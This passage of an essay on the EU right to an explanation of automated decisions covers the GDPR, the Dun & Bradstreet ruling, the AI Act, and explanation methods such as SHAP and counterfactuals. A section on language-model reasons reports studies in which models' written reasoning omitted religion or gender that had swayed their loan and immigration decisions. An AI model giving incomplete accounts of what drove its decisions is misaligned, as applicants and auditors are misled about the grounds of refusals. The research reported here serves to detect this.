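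Selbst and Powles found the drafting history inconclusive. Negotiators rejected many proposals, and because they started from the 1995 Directive, their failure to agree on an addition does not show that they opposed it. The negotiators may also have thought that the information rights in Articles 12 to 15 already covered explanations. Since the GDPR added the word "meaningful" to the Directive's wording, Selbst and Powles could not see how anyone could conclude that it might protect people less than the Directive had.

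### Decisions that are only partly automated

Even if Article 15 requires an explanation, it may do so only for solely automated decisions. Edwards and Veale suggest that it could cover other decisions too, and the words "at least in those cases" support that reading.

Suppose the bank's clerk gives real thought to each application but also uses the model's score, so that the decision falls outside Article 22. The wider reading would still allow the applicant to ask how the model produced the score, but the narrow one would not.

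The wording does not settle whether Article 15(1)(h) applies beyond the decisions covered by Article 22. "At least" is hard to explain if it does not, but the provision lists no other cases, and a controller could read the phrase as encouragement to disclose more than it has to. The question matters a great deal in practice because many organisations use models to support decisions that employees make.

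### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided whether the right exists. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested that she had very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to make the monthly payments.

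The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and a federal court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. When the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce that decision, CK went to the city's administrative court. An expert advised the court that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure Article 15 required.

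The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to obtain a particular result, such as a credit profile, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and the controller cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason not to give one.

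The Court relied partly on the different language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" stress usefulness, the Romanian word stresses relevance, and the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so it would not be enough to give information that only a statistician could use, or information that is clear but has no useful content.

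Handing over a formula therefore does not satisfy the duty. Most applicants could not tell from an equation with dozens of terms why they scored badly, and a detailed description of every step would be no better. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this method.

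CK's case also shows why the word "actually" matters. The Court said that if the agency had produced one score for her and another for the operator, it had to explain how it had actually reached the result that led to the refusal, and a plausible account of another calculation would not be enough.

#### Explanation and contestation

The Court derived the right mainly from its purpose. If a person cannot first understand the reasons for a decision, the Court held, her rights under Article 22(3) to comment on it and contest it do not fully protect her. The main purpose of the information in Article 15(1)(h) is thus to help her use them effectively. The Court cited Recital 71 in support, but located the right in the binding article. (It is a separate question whether someone can successfully contest a decision that nobody has explained.)

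National courts can test an explanation by asking whether the person could use it to dispute the decision. An applicant who is told that an unpaid bill from 2022 made the difference can prove that she paid it, which she couldn't know to do if the bank said only that it had considered "financial information".

#### Trade secrets and other people's data

The agency argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets. The CJEU held that a controller cannot decide this for itself. If it thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it, if any, the data subject may see.

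Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the competing interests must be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. Companies can still keep some details secret if a supervisory authority or court agrees.

The procedure partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that a controller might give a false explanation. CK can check her own data through the general right of access in Article 15. Checking whether the agency treated her as it said may require comparing her score with other people's, and their data protection rights limit what she can see. An authority or court can make the comparison for her. This protects her better than trusting the agency, but it requires a regulator with enough time and expertise, or an applicant prepared to litigate. More than five years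 passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling.

### What remains of the earlier positions

Goodman and Flaxman were right that the GDPR creates a right to an explanation, though the Court gave better reasons than they did. The Court relied on the right of access, while they had concentrated on the notification duties. It also did not adopt their minimum standard, a general account of how inputs relate to predictions. The bank could satisfy the Court by explaining how it used the applicant's own data, without telling her whether the model disadvantages minority applicants.

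The judgment is closest to Selbst and Powles's position. It treats "meaningful information" as a source of the right, assesses the information by what the person can do with it, and leaves the method open. It does not adopt their further suggestion that the explanation should show whether the person has a discrimination claim.

The Court rejected Wachter and colleagues' restriction of Article 15 to system functionality, holding that the explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and "the result of that decision". This defeats their main conclusion, but several of their premises still hold. Recital 71 has no binding force of its own. The right to an explanation still depends on a decision that meets the conditions of Article 22(1), at least as far as the Court has decided, and trade secrets can still limit what the applicant learns. The Court did not discuss the drafting history,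 so it neither accepted nor refuted their account of what the legislators intended.

Those last words appear in the Court's reasoning, but the formal answer at the end of the judgment mentions only the procedure and principles that the controller applied to the person's data. A bank might therefore argue that it can describe its method and list an applicant's data without saying what counted against her. That would be hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning, because the applicant would again have little basis for contesting the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also favours the fuller reading. According to its headline, the person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her "was taken".

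Early commentators thought the ruling strengthened the position of people whose credit scores had not been explained. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, concluded that they can now demand specific, clear explanations of how an agency calculated their credit profile. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, called the judgment important. National courts still have to work out the details, beginning with the Vienna court, which had to decide what explanation Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK.

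The Court said that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which mostly apply before a decision. A bank cannot explain a decision it has not yet made, so the same wording must require different amounts of detail before and after the decision. This weakens the argument that, because the wording is identical, the right of access entitles an applicant only to the information required under Articles 13 and 14.

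The CJEU did not decide whether Edwards and Veale's wider reading is correct. The Vienna court had asked about automated decisions under Article 22(1), and the CJEU's answer covers only those. In SCHUFA the Court had already treated a score as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so the right applies to many credit agencies. It remains uncertain what a bank must tell an applicant when its clerk gives the score limited weight.

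### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so she has the right even if a clerk made the final choice after careful thought.

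The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in the refused applicant's case is the bank. The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". These elements include more than the model. If the clerk also relied on an employer's reference, that could be one of them.

Article 86 covers the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include recruitment, education, access to public benefits and creditworthiness assessments. It excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure, such as those in road traffic or the supply of water and electricity. EU or national law can also create exceptions. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a bank could argue that Article 15 of the GDPR already covers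 its solely automated refusals. Article 86 is therefore most useful for decisions in which a human took a meaningful part. It does not itself entitle anyone to have the decision reviewed.

The date from which people can use this right is less clear. The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable shortly before then. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the EU published them on 24 July. The amendments postpone the main rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III, including the human oversight requirements in Article 14, to 2 December 2027.

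The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could argue that the law classifies no Annex III system as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading follows the dates more closely, but the bank's objection is serious because Article 86 depends on the postponed classification rules.

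*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that they need information from the provider's instructions to explain a decision. Article 13, which requires providers to supply those instructions, has also been postponed. A transitional rule may also exempt private lenders whose systems were in use before the high-risk rules take effect, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly.

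### The Consumer Credit Directive

The refused applicant has a more direct claim under Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Article 18 gives her rights whenever an assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid them by showing that an employee took part. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

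She can ask the lender for human intervention, which the directive defines more fully than the GDPR does. It consists of a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, the chance to express her point of view, and a review of the assessment and the loan decision. The explanation must cover the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing, that she is entitled to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

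This answers several questions that Article 22 leaves open. The explanation is part of the human intervention, so a reviewer who repeats the score without explaining it does not meet the directive's requirements. If she asks, the lender must also reconsider the loan, not just confirm that the software worked correctly. But the reviewer still works for the lender, and the directive does not oblige the lender to change its decision.

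### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) gives similar rights to platform workers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Under Article 11, they can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must explain without undue delay and in plain language, either orally or in writing.

The platform must also give the driver access to a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment for work, the platform must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The drivers who sued Uber over their closed accounts had to go to court to get much of this information.

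Like the Consumer Credit Directive, this directive pairs the explanation with human review. If the driver asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate him. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

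Both directives depend on national legislation. If a member state has not passed the necessary law, an applicant or driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR does not depend on national legislation, because the GDPR is a regulation and applies directly in every member state.

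## What an explanation of a machine-learning decision contains

The Court of Justice requires an explanation that the refused applicant can use, but it lets the bank choose the method. Computer scientists have developed many methods, which explain different aspects of a decision. Two accurate explanations of the same refusal can therefore have little in common, and what the applicant does next may depend on which one she gets.

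### Explaining the model or the case

Edwards and Veale use the term model-centric explanation for information about a model as a whole, which is the same for everyone assessed with it. A bank could say why it built a scoring model, what type of model it is, what data the developers used, how accurate its predictions are for different groups, and how staff tested it for undesirable properties. It could also explain in simplified terms how the inputs usually affect the score.

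A subject-centric explanation concerns how the model treats one particular set of inputs, such as the applicant's own. Edwards and Veale distinguish four kinds, according to the question she wants answered:

- **Sensitivity:** which changes to her data would have changed the outcome?
- **Similar cases:** which people in the training data resemble her most?
- **Demographics:** what are the people who received the same treatment like?
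- **Performance:** how confident is the prediction about her, and does the model misjudge people like her unusually often?

A loan applicant who plans to reapply needs a sensitivity explanation, which shows what changes in her circumstances would have changed the decision. If she suspects that the model works badly for people like her, information about its performance is more useful, because it may show that the refusal was little better than a guess. Explanations based on similar cases are awkward for a bank to give because they disclose other customers' records.

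Explaining one case is usually easier than explaining a whole model. If the model had two inputs, the bank could draw a map of which applicants it accepts. With a hundred inputs, it could not draw one, and there would be far more combinations to describe. How the model treats applicants similar to a particular person may still be simple enough to explain. Edwards and Veale cite a 1987 experiment in which subject-centric explanations helped people complete tasks much better than model-centric ones, even though both contained the same amount of information.

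Sometimes a model's decisions are strange even for inputs close to one applicant's. A diagram by Edwards and Veale shows a person in a small region of refusals, which she could leave by raising or lowering either of two inputs. She would probably want to know why the model has such a region, and she could learn this only from a model-centric explanation.

Edwards and Veale also distinguish explanations by how one obtains them. Decompositional methods open the model and examine its parts, such as the weights in a neural network. Pedagogical methods only query the model, recording its outputs for many inputs and building a simpler account from the pattern. A bank can let an outsider query its model without handing it over, so pedagogical methods are less likely to conflict with trade secrets. But they can still reveal details of the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware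 of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that telling an applicant she needed an income above $3,000 discloses the bank's threshold.

Neither approach helps if people can't make sense of the inputs. Edwards and Veale report that LinkedIn claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user, and that such variables can include how long someone takes to click. If a lender refused someone partly because she was slow to click a button, a truthful explanation would not help her understand the decision.

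### A refusal with three inputs

Suppose a bank calculates its score like this:

Score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 6. The applicant earns €30,000, has one missed payment on record and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses her. Real lending models are far more complicated, but anyone can check the arithmetic in this one.

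One way to explain the refusal is feature attribution, which divides the result among the inputs. It needs a reference, and the bank might choose its average applicant, who earns €35,000, has half a missed payment and has been at the same address for four years. That applicant scores 9.5, which is 4.5 points more than the refused applicant. Each input's contribution to the gap is the refused applicant's value minus the average value, multiplied by the input's weight in the formula.

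The other common method is counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have reversed the refusal. Here, changing any one of the three inputs would have been enough.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap | Value that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €35,000 | −1 | €35,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Years at address | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
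| Score | 5 | 9.5 | −4.5 | 6 or more |

The bank can truthfully present any of the three inputs as the reason for the refusal. Years at address made the largest contribution. Removing the missed payment would raise her score the most, to 8. If she wants to reapply next month, her income may be the only input she can change in time.

Her next step depends on which of these the bank mentions. Suppose the bank mistakenly recorded someone else's missed payment under her name. If the bank mentions the missed payment, she can have the record corrected and get the loan. If it tells her only that she would have needed to earn €35,000, which is also true, she may look for a better-paid job while the error stays on her file.

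None of these explanations would show whether "years at address" stands in for nationality. People who recently moved to the country have usually spent less time at their current address. If citizens average six years and foreign nationals two, a foreign national scores on average four points lower than a citizen with the same income and payment record, and would need another €20,000 of income to make up the difference. Even the complete formula does not reveal this, because it does not include nationality. To detect it, someone has to compare the results of many applicants whose nationality is known.

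The explanations also do not show whether the formula is good. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question of why someone is not creditworthy. Another year in the same flat would get the applicant her loan, but it would not necessarily make her more likely to repay it. The calculation does not settle whether the bank should count years at address at all, which is a question of justification.

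### Attribution in complex models

In the three-input score, each input has a fixed weight, so its contribution is easy to calculate. In a complex model, the effect of one input often depends on the others. Suppose the bank deducts two more points from anyone who has missed at least one payment and has lived at their address for less than three years. The applicant loses these points because of the combination, so it is unclear which input to attribute the loss to.

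A widely used method called SHAP handles this with the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It starts from the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how the score changes at each step. The extra deduction appears when the second of the two inputs, the missed payment and the years at address, is swapped in. SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders, so each of these inputs is assigned one of the two points.

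LIME, another common method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the model only near her own data, and whoever uses the method chooses how near. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell show in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that simple local models like this can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance, even when there is only one input.

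### How to find a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals partly to avoid these difficulties, since the applicant does not need to understand the model to use one. Let x be her data, f(x) her score and y′ the score she needs. A computer searches for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the required score. The second part, d, measures how far the altered data are from her real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two. When λ is small, the search stays close to her real data and may not reach approval, so the computer repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the required score.

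In the example, suppose that only income can change and that a €10,000 change counts as a distance of 1. With λ = 1, the search returns an income of €33,750, which gives a score of 5.75 and still results in a refusal. With λ = 10, it returns €34,875, which gives a score of 5.975. As λ grows, the income returned approaches €35,000.

When several inputs can change, which counterfactual is closest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much people typically differ on that input (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain. Suppose applicants typically differ by €10,000 in income, one missed payment and one year at their address. The extra €5,000 is then a distance of 0.5, while removing the missed payment or adding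 a year is a distance of 1, so the bank would tell the applicant about her income. But if applicants typically differ by four years at their address, one more year is a distance of 0.25, and the bank would tell her about the extra year instead.

The search can also return impossible values. With the first set of distances, the closest solution of all is to remove a third of a missed payment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search suggested values such as 0.3 and −1. With one distance measure, it gave a student an earlier grade average of 8.4, although the maximum is normally 4. With another, it left the grades almost unchanged and raised the exam score.

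Once Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell allowed only the two valid codes for race, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. This was evidence that the network gave black students lower predictions because of their race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because it describes only some of the inputs on which the decision depends. They conclude that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

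### Fidelity and unusual applicants

A bank may have to simplify a complex model to explain it. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. If a short list of rules gives the same answer as the model for 9,500 of 10,000 applicants, its fidelity is 95%. Some loss of fidelity is almost unavoidable. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) note in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a complete explanation could replace the model, and Edwards and Veale ask why anyone would keep an opaque model if a readable one performed just as well.

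Edwards and Veale worry that the people most likely to ask for an explanation may get the least accurate ones. People are more likely to ask if a decision seems odd to them, and it may seem odd because their circumstances are unusual compared with the data behind the model. But simplifying a model to explain it means keeping its main patterns and dropping the exceptions, which may include these people's cases.

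An average match rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have unusual histories, and 400 of the 500 mismatches are among them. The rules then match the model for almost 99% of ordinary applicants but only 60% of unusual ones. A woman who has just returned from ten years abroad might be told that her income was too low, when the model's decision was based on a rare combination of high savings and no credit record.

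Edwards and Veale presented this as a possibility and said that empirical research was lacking. How often it happens is uncertain, since many people with ordinary histories also ask why they were refused a loan. A bank could find out by measuring fidelity separately for people who request explanations.

Counterfactuals largely avoid the problem if the bank computes them on the model itself, because it can enter the changed data and check whether the result is an approval. A counterfactual may still be useless to an unusual applicant if it describes a combination of circumstances that no real person has.

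### When the explainer has opposing interests

An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a customer may want one that she cannot use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals are unsuitable when the interests of the explanation's provider and recipient conflict in this way.

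They argue that there is usually no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, so a court has no correct answer to compare with the bank's explanation. The bank has to make several technical choices to produce any explanation, and it can make them in whatever way suits it without lying.

An explanation depends partly on the method used to produce it. When Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction about one person, the methods gave different results for which inputs mattered most. A single method may also give several explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs.

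An explanation also depends on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On breast cancer data, the explanations from a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels, so an explanation can look reasonable even when the model has learned nothing.

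The bank can also choose the reference group. In the three-input example, suppose it compares the applicant with young customers, who on average earn €25,000, have half a missed payment, have spent one year at their address and score 4.5. Her income and her years at the address now contribute +1 each, and her missed payment contributes −1.5. Her years at the address, previously the main reason for her refusal, now count in her favour, although neither her data nor the formula has changed.

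These results show how much freedom a bank has in choosing an explanation, but they are not evidence that banks abuse it. A selective explanation can still be useful, since an applicant who is told about a missed payment can dispute it whatever the bank's motives. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to simple, interpretable models, but they leave this to future research. The three-input score suggests that a bank using such a model can still choose which explanation to give, but the bank could publish the whole formula, and the applicant could then work out the other explanations herself.

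Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query a complex model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could detect selective explanations. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the best under the provider's own ranking rule.

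In one example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender prefers counterfactuals that change as few inputs as possible, and the best one is that she would have been approved if she earned €28,000 and were a man. To avoid mentioning gender, the lender can switch to a different rule after seeing the options. If it ranks them by overall distance, the best one is that she would have been approved if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were 31. Both rules are standard, so an auditor who sees only the second would have little reason to object.

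Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked explanations were difficult to detect even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary differences between settings often affected the quality of explanations more than deliberate selection did. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection. For instance, a bank that had to fix its ranking rule before seeing any applications could not change the rule to hide an awkward result.

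### What legal experts thought of the explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which experts on the GDPR judged explanations of loan refusals. The researchers contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were a bank's legal adviser. The refusals came from a model that the researchers had trained on German credit data and that was about 82% accurate.

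All nine experts saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole, and most found it unclear and of little use to a customer. They preferred explanations of the individual decision. Six also saw counterfactuals, which they found helpful for understanding the decision, and a small majority thought a customer could use them to contest it. They did not think counterfactuals were adequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought counterfactuals would please a customer who wanted to reapply, but could not see how they would help anyone assess discrimination.

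The experts disagreed more about the other methods. Eight experts saw SHAP charts of the individual decision and split evenly on whether these would help a customer contest it. Four saw explanations in the form of rules, and their ratings of how well they understood the decision ranged from not at all to very well. Several experts wanted plain text instead of charts.

Each expert saw one customer whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly classed as high-risk, and their answers differed little between the two. If the experts had been able to recognise the mistake from the explanation, they might have treated the two cases differently, but the study did not test this directly.

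Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and only some of them saw each method. The result still fits the three-input example, where a counterfactual could help the applicant correct her record but not discover discrimination. The experts were less suspicious about conflicts of interest than Bordt and colleagues were. In the questionnaires, none of them raised concerns about a conflict between the bank and its customer, although some saw conflicts when interviewed. State and colleagues had assumed that the bank was giving truthful explanations voluntarily, which removed much of the reason to worry.

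### Reasons written by language models

A bank could also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide on the application and give its reasons. The applicant would then get fluent sentences instead of a chart. Researchers call such reasons faithful if they reflect how the model reached its answer, so faithfulness is another name for fidelity. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts faithful reasons with plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people.

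A language model's explanation of its own earlier answer is open to doubt. Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model asked for such an explanation runs again and predicts more text. It has no access to a record of the calculations behind the first answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the result, but it may still leave out things that mattered.

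Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in decisions about loans, jobs and university places. They created pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion, and gave both versions to a model. Among the pairs where the decision changed, they tested whether the changes favoured one side more than chance would explain. Another language model checked whether the written reasoning gave the attribute as a reason. They counted the attribute as an unstated bias if the reasoning did so in no more than 30% of these pairs.

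The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the applications had identical finances and differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model's reasoning for the refusal treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, while its reasoning for the approval treated the ratio as outweighed by his creditworthiness.

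A human reviewer who read only the refusal would check the debt ratio, find it correct and probably uphold the decision. But the effects were small. In the hiring task, the unstated biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found shifted acceptance rates by about three to five percentage points. In many other cases, the reasoning did cite the attribute. The seven models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

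*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in immigration decisions. The language models it tested generated statements that gender should not influence such decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. They raised the accuracy of predictions for every model in the study, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the findings on loans, because an explanation can describe most of what drives a model's decisions and still omit a factor, such as religion, that changes the outcome for a few applicants.

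Researchers can also test the reasons a model gives by asking it which change to the input would alter its answer, then making that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) did this and found that larger models were better at predicting their own behaviour. The suggested change worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used a different test, found no clear benefit from size beyond a modest level of ability.

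*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. A single test of the applicant's case would therefore prove little. To find out whether her debts caused the refusal, the bank would have to run her application many times with her real debts and many times with lower ones, then compare the approval rates.

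## Edwards and Veale: why an explanation is not a sufficient remedy

An explanation can be accurate and easy to read, and the refused applicant will still not have her loan. Lilian Edwards, an internet lawyer, and Michael Veale, a machine-learning specialist, built a broader argument around this gap in *Slave to the Algorithm?* in 2017, when scholars were still debating whether the GDPR gave a right to an explanation at all. Edwards and Veale argue from four premises:

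1. The right, as the GDPR words it, misses many of the systems that do harm.
2. People often want the outcome undone and have little interest in the reasons for it.
3. Most individuals lack the time, money, expertise and power to make use of an explanation.
4. The harms often fall on groups, while the right belongs to individuals.

Edwards and Veale argue that a right to an explanation is unlikely to be a complete remedy, and that the search for one may be "at best distracting" and may at worst give people a false sense of protection. They still accept that an explanation could help a person overturn a credit refusal or a wrongful denial of welfare benefits, and they expect people who can explore how a system behaves to understand it and use it better.

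### Harmful systems that the right does not reach

Edwards and Veale tested the GDPR against cases that had already caused public anger. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. The scores were at least nominally advisory, because a judge still made the decision. A similar system in Europe would therefore not make solely automated decisions, and Article 22 would not apply to it. (The GDPR as a whole would not apply either, since a separate EU directive covers policing and criminal justice.)

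Their other main example is a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University. She examined the adverts that Google AdSense displayed on two websites in response to searches for 2,184 names, each associated with a racial group. Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced far more adverts containing the word "arrest" than names associated with white people. On one of the sites, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to produce an advert suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney ruled out actual criminal records as the cause, but she could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or society was at fault.

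No employee chose these adverts, so the process was fully automated. But it is doubtful that displaying an advert is a decision about a particular person, and even more doubtful that one advert significantly affects that person, who can ignore it. Edwards and Veale also noticed a problem with the rules on sensitive data. Article 22(4) offers extra safeguards when a decision is based on data such as ethnic origin. To invoke them, Sweeney would have had to know that the system used her race, or other data that stood in for it, which she could have learned only from the explanation she was trying to get.

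Court rulings since 2023 have weakened this premise. After *SCHUFA*, a credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 by describing its score as advice if lenders draw strongly on it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disregarded Uber's reviewers because Uber could not prove what they contributed. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later confirmed the right to an explanation, which Edwards and Veale had thought too uncertain to rely on. The premise still holds for a score that an official seriously weighs against other evidence. It also holds for Sweeney's adverts, because none of these rulings makes an ordinary advert a decision with significant effects.

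### What a better-drafted right would change

A legislature can close gaps of this kind. In their 2018 sequel, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale examined two attempts to do so.

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 gives people a right to an explanation when a public authority makes a decision about them "on the basis of an algorithmic treatment". A decree of March 2017 lists what the authority must disclose on request:

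- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation;
- the operations that the algorithm carried out.

If a French official consults a score and thinks carefully before refusing someone a benefit, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because a human took a meaningful part in the decision. The French right to an explanation still applies, and it requires the authority to show how it applied the system's parameters to that person, not just describe the system in general. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

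The French right covers only public administration, so it would not help a bank's customer, and it excludes areas such as defence and national security. Edwards and Veale also expect courts to use the words "where appropriate" to refuse disclosure of the weights in some cases, such as when the inputs mean nothing to an ordinary person or when nobody can add an explanation facility to an old system.

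The second attempt was the modernisation of Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty on data protection that any country can join. One option in the draft was a right to an explanation of all automated decisions, without the restrictions of Article 22. The British government copied this right into its Data Protection Bill, but only in the part on the intelligence services. Edwards and Veale called this British provision one of the most advanced of its kind in the world, but predicted that nobody would use it because of the exemptions for national security. The modernised convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2018, entitles people to know the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

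Even if every country extended the French rule to banks, that would refute only the first premise. The other three concern what happens once a person has the right to an explanation, which is why the sequel is subtitled "From a 'Right to an Explanation' to a 'Right to Better Decisions'?"

### People who want the outcome undone

By 2017 the Court of Justice had heard few cases about harm done by algorithms. In the best known, *Google Spain*, Mario Costeja González did not ask for an explanation. EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain* recounts how a search for his name produced a link to an old newspaper announcement advertising the sale of his property because of social security debts, which he had long since repaid. He asked the newspaper to stop showing the page, without success, and later turned to Google.

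In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data it processes when it lists web pages. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), a person can ask the operator directly to deal with a link to a page containing their personal data, and can go to the authorities if it refuses. Edwards and Veale observe that Costeja González wanted the link removed and apparently had no interest in why Google ranked the page so highly. They see the same wish in European lawsuits over Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested damaging words after people's names. They also mention the Google Photos app, which labelled black people as gorillas. An explanation could help the developers avoid repeating that error, but it would do nothing for the people who had been insulted.

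*Google Spain* is weaker evidence for the premise than it appears, because Costeja González could see exactly what was wrong and needed no explanation. A person with a bad credit score usually cannot see what is wrong. In the later cases, OQ, CK and the Uber drivers all asked for information, though presumably they also wanted something more, such as a loan or their work back. The premise is right about people's final aim, but some of them cannot achieve it until they know what to dispute.

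### The transparency fallacy

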